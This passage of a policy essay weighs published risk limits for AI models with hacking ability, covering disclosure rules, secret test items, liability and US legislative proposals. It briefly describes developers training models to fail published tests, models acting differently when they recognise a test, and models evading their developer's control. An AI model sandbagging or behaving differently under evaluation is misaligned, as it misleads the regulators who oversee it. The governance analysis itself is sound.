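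The analysts' middle estimate is that a public release would raise the annual chance of a very large attack by 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit. Their cautious estimate is 1 in 400, which exceeds it. For release to vetted defenders only, the cautious estimate is 1 in 5,000, so Kestrel goes to them first. After 90 days of repairs, the analysts lower the cautious estimate for public release to 1 in 1,100, just inside the limit, though another competent team might have estimated 1 in 900.

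Smaller attacks are harder still. The analysts expect a public release to add $650 million a year in damage from these attacks, so the developer needs at least $150 million in benefits. Defenders have used Kestrel to find 2,000 serious flaws. Maintainers have patched 300 of them, and 200 of those patches have reached most machines, so only those 200 count toward the benefits.

The value of 200 patches depends on how many of the flaws attackers would have used. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 14 exploited flaws among 1,061 found with AI, or 1.3%, and a similar rate for flaws in general.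 If each exploited flaw would have cost $100 million, the patches saved about $46 million at Google's rate and about $260 million at VulnCheck's, so Kestrel passes only at VulnCheck's rate.

Neither rate is obviously right. Half of the flaws that Google attributed to AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws, so they may be more useful to attackers than the average flaw. But VulnCheck also found that more than 23,000 Glasswing findings had led to only 126 published vulnerability records and one known case of exploitation. That is a reason not to credit a developer with every flaw on its list.

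Reviewers using the sample guidance must therefore judge the tier, the variety of the tests and the value of a patch. They would have to make the same judgments without it, but with it the developer and outsiders could see which judgments decided the case.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has published criteria for a similar decision about dangerous cyber knowledge. When one of its agencies discovers a software flaw that the maker does not know about, the government can tell the maker, so that it can patch the flaw for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into other people's systems. It decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the agencies' interests in the flaw.

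The government set up the process in 2010 and kept its existence classified until 2014, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. It revealed the process while denying a report that the National Security Agency had secretly exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic. The first charter became public through a lawsuit in 2016. In November 2017 the White House published a revised 14-page charter, which its cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, presented as a step towards transparency (Henderson 2017, *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure*).

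The 2017 charter groups its criteria under four headings. The defensive criteria include how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether a patch is feasible. The other three headings cover the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, the effect on relations with companies, and the effect on relations with other countries. Disclosure is the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

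Under the original charter, an agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation. The other agencies have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If they can't agree, the review board votes. Its members include the CIA and the NSA, which exploit flaws, and the Department of Homeland Security, which defends against them. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to disclose the flaw. If the board chooses secrecy, it must reconsider every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign states are exploiting the flaw.

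That last rule is a good model for revising AI guidance because it combines a fixed date with an event. It also changes some decisions. Of the 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year, 10 were ones the government had earlier decided to keep secret, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence.

That page is also the main evidence for the complaint that the outcomes stayed hidden, because it gives the number of flaws disclosed but not the number kept. Officials used to say they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If the 29 new disclosures were 90% of that year's new cases, the board kept about three flaws, and if they were half, it kept 29. The published figure is consistent with both, so nobody outside can tell whether the board follows its stated default.

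Senator Ron Wyden published the page, and one of his aides complained to Zero Day that the public also cannot see how often the agencies agree, how often those interested in attack outvote those interested in defence, or how many decisions follow an appeal. Flaws that an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement, or gets from a foreign government on similar terms, never go through the review. The intelligence community does not track how many of the disclosed flaws have patches.

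The process has two further weaknesses that matter for AI. First, Katie Moussouris, who later defended Anthropic in the Fable 5 dispute, points out that nobody has a reliable formula for calculating the risk from a flaw. Even Microsoft, where she used to work, struggles to tell how many other products contain a vulnerable piece of its code. Second, the process is mostly policy rather than law, so a president can reverse its default of disclosing flaws and need only inform the intelligence committees in Congress.

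Still, the VEP charter shows that a government can publish criteria in this area without helping attackers. It lists the questions officials ask about a flaw but reveals nothing about the flaws themselves. The NSA, which also decides which AI models the US framework covers, has worked under the charter for years. Unlike the VEP, an AI version should include a yearly count of the models reviewed, delayed, restricted and exempted, and of the decisions appealed.

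The comparison is limited because an AI developer can adjust its model to pass a known test, whereas a software flaw doesn't change when officials publish their criteria.

### Secrecy and publication

Secrecy has benefits. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order but concedes that a classified test keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A columnist at Semafor argues that the science is too young for a real safety certificate, so the review mainly gives the government early knowledge of what is coming. That knowledge is useful for both attack and defence, and a government would want to keep it private.

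Published tests can also stop measuring what they should. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models may solve some hacking challenges because public solutions were in their training data. That would make a model look more capable than it is, whereas most developers under review would want it to look less capable. A developer that hoped to stay in a low tier could train its model to fail the published tasks. One that hoped for a good safeguard score could train its classifier on the published prompts. Suppose a classifier blocks 95% of new prohibited requests, and the developer has trained it on 900 of the 1,000 prompts in the test. It would block those 900 and about 95 of the other 100, for a score of 99.5%. It would pass Tier 2 in the specimen, although its true failure rate of 5% is five times the limit.

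Secrecy first harms the developers who are not shown the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed its August framework to a selected group of companies and generally left out smaller and open-source ones. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either term. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies with open-weight models do not know whether they could submit one. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. A small company that doesn't know what the government expects cannot budget for safeguards or plan a release date.

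The public gets even less information. Hickok notes that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the GAO, the auditor that found the weak point in the review of pathogen research. According to CBS News, neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Drug and car regulators, by contrast, publish at least some of their criteria, and courts and journalists can examine their decisions later.

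The government also keeps more secret than security requires. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies for the unclassified parts of the framework and asked for a court order by 30 September. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson saying that the government would not necessarily broadcast something just because it was unclassified. That is a preference for privacy, which the arguments about adversaries don't support.

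The arguments for secrecy apply to test tasks, intelligence about attackers and what the government can detect, but hardly to a limit on harm or a tier described in words. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a regulator tolerates a 1 in 1,000 risk, and OpenAI has published a description very close to Tier 3 since 2025.

### Public criteria with secret test items

The obvious compromise is for a regulator to publish the limits, the tiers, the required scores and the kinds of task in the test, but keep the tasks themselves secret. This is close to what 28 organisations asked for on 9 September in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The signatories, which ranged from the Center for American Progress to the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, accepted that the government might withhold some portions of the framework for security but wanted its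 standards, requirements and structure made public.

If testers send secret tasks to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can record the tasks and train on them. The August framework may prevent this, since Nolan reports that the government will hold submitted models in high-security environments, log all access in detail and limit access for the developer's staff. Testers could also retire a third of the tasks every six months and publish the retired tasks that would not help attackers, so that outsiders could check whether they matched the public description and were hard enough.

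A developer that fails a secret test cannot easily show that the test was wrong. The problem is worse in the US scheme, because the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists would keep the test classified but have outside experts with security clearance check it. These experts would come from government-funded research centres that cannot take much other work, so they would depend on the Defense Department for money rather than on AI developers. That makes them better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure. The federation admits that the outside check would take more time and money.

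Even if nobody leaks a task, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and Rosen and Covino note in *After Mythos* that models increasingly show awareness of being tested. Testers can make the tasks look more like ordinary work, but they can't be sure that this is enough. Even so, the compromise gives up very little security and gives smaller developers most of what they need to plan. The public could judge the rules and, with yearly counts, whether officials applied them.

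### Numbers that go out of date

Critics often object that any published number will be obsolete within months. Rosen and Covino cite an estimate that model performance doubles every four months, and say that models outgrow tests as fast as they improve. At that rate, performance would rise eightfold between yearly reviews and nearly threefold between six-monthly ones. Ferren and Nguyen warn that evaluators who can't keep up will test outdated models against outdated threats. AISI's hardest network took five months to build and lasted less than a year as a test.

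The objection is right about test scores but much weaker against limits on harm, which need not change with each model. Guidance can therefore keep the harm limit and the tiers in a main document that rarely changes, and put test scores and block rates in an annex that the regulator revises often. Once software makers have fixed most of the flaws that a Tier 3 model can find, the regulator could also use a revision to move that ability down a tier and allow open weights.

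Event triggers help when change outpaces scheduled reviews, but the regulator has to choose them carefully. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers counted 28 exploited vulnerabilities that they rated high risk in 2025, and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly rate roughly quadrupled, so the specimen's rule would have required a revision. A rule based on zero-days would not have, because they rose only from 8 a month to 11. A good trigger also specifies the response. For example, Rosen and Covino suggest tying warning signs about rival countries' AI to measures such as stronger export controls or more spending on automated defence.

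Regulators sometimes miss their own deadlines, as the British government did with its nuclear definitions, so the guidance should specify what happens when they do. The old annex could stay in force, but any model that passes nearly all the old tests would be released only to vetted users until new tests are ready. This would give developers a reason to help write the new tests.

### A limit that becomes a target

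Once a regulator publishes a limit, developers may aim only to meet it. If Tier 2 requires a 99% block rate, a company that could reach 99.9% cheaply may stop at 99%, which lets through ten times as many prohibited requests. The problem is worse when the limit applies to an estimate. If developers stopped reducing risk once their middle estimate fell just below 1 in 1,000, the true risk would exceed the limit in about half of all releases, and in more than half if they also favoured analysts who gave lower figures.

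The specimen's rule on cautious estimates reduces that share to about 1 in 20, if the analysts judge their own uncertainty correctly. The combined limit on all releases also helps, because a developer that used its whole allowance each time would exhaust the total for everyone. HSE's ALARP rule applies even to a company that already meets the limit. In the Tier 2 example, the company would have to move to 99.9% because it could do so cheaply. A regulator could also publish each model's measured scores, so that customers and insurers could see which companies had only met the minimum.

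Without a public limit on risk, each developer sets its own and seldom states it. A published limit might lead the most careful developers to relax a little, which is a real drawback. It would also force the least careful to improve, which probably matters more in cybersecurity because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

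## How a public threshold would divide responsibility

A published limit would set how much risk a developer may add by releasing a model. Someone would still have to show that a particular model meets the limit, choose its users, watch for misuse, withdraw the model if necessary and answer for any harm. Outsiders bear much of the risk, which is a good reason for a public body to choose the limit, but it doesn't settle who should do these other tasks.

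### Four ways to divide the work

In 2026 developers mostly set their own risk limits, checked their own models and decided whether to release them. If a public body set the limit, developers could still make release decisions but face penalties for exceeding it. Alternatively, each model might need a certificate from a licensed evaluator, a private organisation that the government authorises to check developers' work. Under the most demanding arrangement, a regulator would have to approve each release in advance, as drug regulators do with medicines.

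| Task | Developer decides alone | Developer decides under a published limit | Licensed evaluator certifies | Regulator approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the level | Developer | Public body | Public body | Public body |
| Proving a model meets it | Developer, to its own satisfaction | Developer, with evidence the regulator can check | Evaluator, using the developer's evidence and its own tests | Regulator, using the developer's evidence and its own tests |
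| Deciding who gets access | Developer | Developer, within the limit | Developer, within the certificate | Regulator sets the groups, developer picks the users |
| Watching for misuse | Developer | Developer, with a duty to report | Developer, with checks by the evaluator | Developer, with a duty to report |
| Withdrawing a model | Developer | Developer, or the regulator after a breach | Developer, or the regulator on the evaluator's warning | Developer or regulator |
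| Answering for harm | Developer, with no agreed test of fault | Developer for a breach, public body for the level | Developer, evaluator for a careless certificate, public body for the level | Developer and regulator, who can blame each other |

The developer watches for misuse under every arrangement, because only it can see what users ask its model to do. With open weights, nearly everything depends on the proof before release, so a certificate or approval matters more than it does for a model on the developer's own servers.

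A published limit would also let a hospital that suffered an attack take its complaint to the legislature if it thought the limit was too lax, or to court if it thought the developer had exceeded it. At present, both complaints go to the developer, which can reply that it used its best judgment.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

In late June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

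Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, according to OpenAI, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached the company's own Critical threshold. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol had found the beginnings of an exploit but never produced a working one. Officials evidently used a different standard, which they did not publish.

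The preview opened on 26 June to about 20 companies, after the government reportedly approved each one. OpenAI sent officials the names, and the officials gave feedback. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary but said it should not become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already told employees that this was not the company's preferred approach to releases.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then tested GPT-5.6, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. In early July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official replied that no permission was "required or granted", and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That was correct under the June order, which rules out mandatory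 licensing. But the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models only two weeks before the preview, so OpenAI had good reason to doubt that complying with a government request was optional.

If one of the 20 companies had carelessly let an attacker use the model, OpenAI could have said that the government had cleared the company, and the government could have said that the choice was OpenAI's. A hospital that wanted access would have faced the same uncertainty, since neither OpenAI nor the government clearly had the power to add it to the list. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who calls this an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

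Published criteria for trusted partners would have made blame easier to assign. OpenAI would have been responsible if it admitted a company that did not meet the criteria, and the government would have been responsible if the criteria let in careless companies. Officials could still have seen the list of names, as long as they said whether they were advising on it or approving it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from Congress

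Both companies proposed federal legislation in June. They agreed on testing and disclosure but differed on whether the government should be able to stop a release.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a model. The developer would make the release decision, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

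Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, argues that this evaluation is mandatory but close to advisory. The deadline rule, which automatically permits release if CAISI hasn't finished in time, weakens the evaluation further when CAISI is busiest. If CAISI could finish three evaluations before the deadline and companies submitted five models, two could be released unevaluated. Khan suggests a limited extension instead.

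Ball took the opposite view in a comment that appears in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He thought testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified material, was the way to keep evaluation from turning into licensing. OpenAI's plan would certainly be harder for a government to abuse. Publication would also put some pressure on developers, because one that ignored a warning from CAISI would struggle to argue later that it had been careful. But as Khan points out, neither disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo a biological disaster.

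In September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national requirements, including evaluation gates before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top executive also endorsed compulsory third-party reviews. But OpenAI's statement named no federal bill, and Congress and regulators would still have to decide how much authority evaluators get, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). So it is unclear whether anyone could block the release of a model that did badly in its evaluation.

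Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) calls for a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. It would cover only developers that build very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or have an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. An independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's risk report and say whether it disagreed with the conclusions.

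Under one of the framework's several enforcement options, an agency could act if the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court and forbid it to rely on its own assessment of the risk. That last restriction would give evaluators a great deal of power, because an agency with secret intelligence about attackers might have no case to bring if an evaluator was satisfied with a model.

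In October it emerged that Anthropic had shown a draft bill to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying Politico, describes how it would work:

- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, but not according to the result.
- An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind the bill covers would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
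- Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other agency could suspend it.
- The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and above the familiar harm line of 50 casualties or $1 billion. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act on smaller harms or other kinds of harm, such as fraud. Under the draft, a model that seemed about to cause an attack with 40 deaths and $900 million in damage would stay available unless the developer withdrew it or the government used some other law. The draft also does not specify how likely the harm must be. A 1 in 20 chance of a billion-dollar attack within a year would be 50 times the limit in the specimen guidance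 above, but a judge might not consider the attack imminent.

Several critics think the draft asks too much of the government. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), Nathan Calvin complains that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer, and that Commerce would have to show that no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the bill "pretty reasonable" overall but is surprised that the government would not license the evaluators. He expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. He accepts that weaker emergency powers might make sense to someone who doesn't trust the executive branch with them.

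Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the harm line came from California law and probably needed to be reconsidered. He also said the bill would leave export controls in place. If so, Commerce could suspend another model by private letter, as it did with Fable 5, without meeting the bill's test or going to the judge.

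The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In its June framework, Anthropic had said that Congress should override such laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft does not seem to meet that condition, and Cimino promised to revise this part.

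### The FRONTIER Act

Bullock and thezvi both consider Anthropic's draft weaker than the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. The bill defines acceptable risk without using a number. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

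That definition sets no upper limit on risk, a weakness HSE also found in cost-benefit analysis. A model with expected benefits of $2 billion a year and a 1 in 100 yearly chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe would pass, because its expected loss is $1 billion a year. A yearly limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of such a catastrophe would rule it out.

Licensed evaluators would assess the largest developers at least every six months but would not have to certify each model before release, so the bill falls between two columns of the table. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers themselves would still weigh the risks and benefits of releasing a dangerous model. In May the group had proposed requiring companies to pass a government review to win federal contracts, CNA reported. That requirement would give developers a strong reason to cooperate,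 but a company that could do without the contracts could still release a model that failed the review.

The bill's supporters like its flexibility. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which also supports the bill, points out that the government could revoke an evaluator's licence if its work proved inadequate. But the bill provides little support for the official who would issue the licences. It establishes the post in a single line of its definitions, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises this weakness.

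An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, as in Anthropic's draft. The Secretary could then suspend the model without asking a judge. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says this process would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one to Anthropic might still fall outside that rule, because it cited foreign military intelligence rather than such a risk.

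Developers would get written reasons and a hearing, but courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until a final order followed. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a suspension of that length could begin and end before a judge considered it. Postponing review is easier to justify for biology, where a week's delay in acting could cause irreversible harm, than for most hacking risks. Anthropic's draft gives developers more protection from a hostile government, but it protects the public less well if the courts are slow.

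LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if this Congress does not pass it.

### Whether meeting the standard should protect a developer

Victims of an attack may sue the developer whose model the attacker used. In a negligence case, they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. Meeting a public standard could excuse the developer completely, which lawyers call a safe harbour. It could instead count as evidence of reasonable care, as compliance with a safety regulation commonly does in US courts. Or the court could ignore it.

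The choice affects how much a developer does beyond the minimum. Suppose a model meets the published limit, and one more safeguard would cost $2 million and prevent $5 million in expected damage. Assume that a court that ignored the standard would always find it careless to skip such a safeguard, and that a court that treated compliance as evidence would do so half the time. The developer's expected payments if it skips the safeguard would be:

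| Effect of meeting the standard | If every victim can trace the attack to the model | If 1 in 5 can |
|---|---|---|
| Excuses the developer | $0 | $0 |
| Counts as evidence | $2.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Changes nothing | $5 million | $1 million |

If every victim could trace the attack, the developer would pay for the safeguard unless the standard excused the developer from doing so. If only 1 in 5 could, skipping the safeguard would be cheaper under all three rules. Lawsuits are therefore a poor substitute for a rule like ALARP, which would require the safeguard directly. Lawsuits would work better if developers had to keep records that let investigators trace an attack.

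A full excuse would make developers' legal position clear, let insurers price the remaining risk, and give developers a strong reason to comply. But it would also protect a developer that knew of a danger the standard had missed. If courts ignored the standard, that developer would have to act on what it knew, but complying would give it little legal protection, and fear of lawsuits might lead it to block too much legitimate work. Treating compliance as evidence is the best of the three options, provided that breaking the standard counts heavily against a developer.

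Anthropic's framework says that complying with a federal regime should not in itself bring immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. A court could then consider compliance along with other evidence. OpenAI rejects only "blanket" safe harbours, so a narrower one might be compatible with its blueprint. Khan calls this a stance rather than a standard, and says Congress would have to specify who can sue, what care it expects and whether compliance is an excuse or merely evidence.

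The FRONTIER Act protects evaluators far more than developers. If a catastrophe followed an assessment, victims could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. A company that lost $1 billion could recover nothing from the evaluator. Without some protection, evaluators might refuse the work, since one judgment could bankrupt them. But this much protection leaves the loss of a licence as almost the only penalty for carelessness.

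Responsibility is harder to divide in biology because several organisations may contribute to one accident. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* points out that the AI developer knows what its model can do, the researcher knows the purpose of the project, and the laboratory controls the experiment. None of them sees the whole risk. An outbreak could also harm people in countries where none of them operates, and it may be unclear which country's courts would hear the case.

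### One attack under four arrangements

Kestrel, the invented model from the specimen guidance, has been public for six months when its developer learns on a Monday that someone has posted a severe jailbreak. On Wednesday, a gang uses the jailbreak to write an exploit and shuts down 30 hospitals, causing 12 deaths and $300 million in damage. The developer fixes the jailbreak on Thursday.

If the developer had set its own rules, it might have promised only to respond "promptly". The patients' families would have to persuade a court that three days was too slow, and the developer could reply that its rivals take just as long.

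Under the specimen's published limit, the developer had one day to fix the jailbreak or suspend the function. It did neither, so a regulator could penalise it without arguing about what "promptly" means, and the families would have strong evidence of carelessness. If the gang had struck within the first day, the developer would not yet have broken the rule. The families could still argue that it should have acted faster, but they might also ask the regulator why it had allowed a whole day.

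If a licensed evaluator were involved, investigators would also ask whether it had tested the developer's ability to make repairs within a day. If the evaluator had reported a weakness and the developer had ignored it, most of the blame would return to the developer. The FRONTIER Act's immunity seems to cover only harm above its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. Oddly, the families might therefore be able to sue the evaluator over this attack but not over a much larger one.

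If a regulator had approved Kestrel, the developer would say that officials had accepted its plan for handling jailbreaks. The regulator could suspend the model at once, and legislators could question the officials in public. But victims usually cannot sue a US regulator over such a judgment, so the approval might weaken their case against the developer without giving them anyone else to sue. Making a published one-day deadline a condition of approval would keep the approval from weakening their case, because the developer would have missed the deadline.

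### Overcautious regulators and passive developers

Officials who approve releases have a reason to be too cautious. Journalists can name the victims of an attack that an approved model assisted, and the official who signed the approval, but nobody can say which hospitals a delayed model would have protected. In an earlier example, general release of a model added $350 million in damage and prevented $400 million. If the public blamed the regulator for all the damage that a release added but only a tenth of the damage that a delay allowed, approving the model would expose the regulator to blame for $350 million in damage and spare it blame for only $40 million.

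Britain's nuclear regulation suggests that such caution can build up over time. In the United States, by contrast, the government lifted its 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within three weeks of imposing each. A published limit would help officials resist pressure in either direction, because they could show whether a model had met it. They should also have to publish their reasons for refusing a model, so that excessive caution would be visible.

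If a regulator misses its review deadline, it could let the developer offer the model to vetted defenders while the review continues. This would be better than releasing the model automatically or waiting indefinitely. Defenders would get most of the early benefit, and the developer would still have a reason to supply evidence quickly.

Evaluators would face pressure to be both cautious and lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer did not make. A cautious evaluator might therefore recommend every repair it could think of, and bury the important ones in a long list. But the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, and could hire a more lenient one next time. Anthropic suggests that agencies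 rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Khan asks whether private evaluators are necessary while there are only about five leading developers, since the government might be able to assess those developers faster and more independently.

Diario TI reports that SB 813, a California law signed in September, will lead to criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks, though it does not require developers to hire them.

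Developers might also stop using their own judgment once a model has passed. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, and a company with official approval might not have done the same. Suppose Kestrel's developer discovers after release that the model can attack a type of hospital equipment that no test covered. If approval excused the developer from liability, warning the regulator could cost it sales and bring no legal benefit, whereas if approval were only evidence that it had taken care, staying silent would count against it in court.

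A standard could also require the developer to report such discoveries. The FRONTIER Act gives evaluators seven days to file a new report when they conclude that an earlier finding no longer holds. A similar deadline would suit developers, who will often know first. Some managers would still prefer not to report, so the whistleblower protections that Anthropic and OpenAI both propose would matter even for a model that had passed every test.
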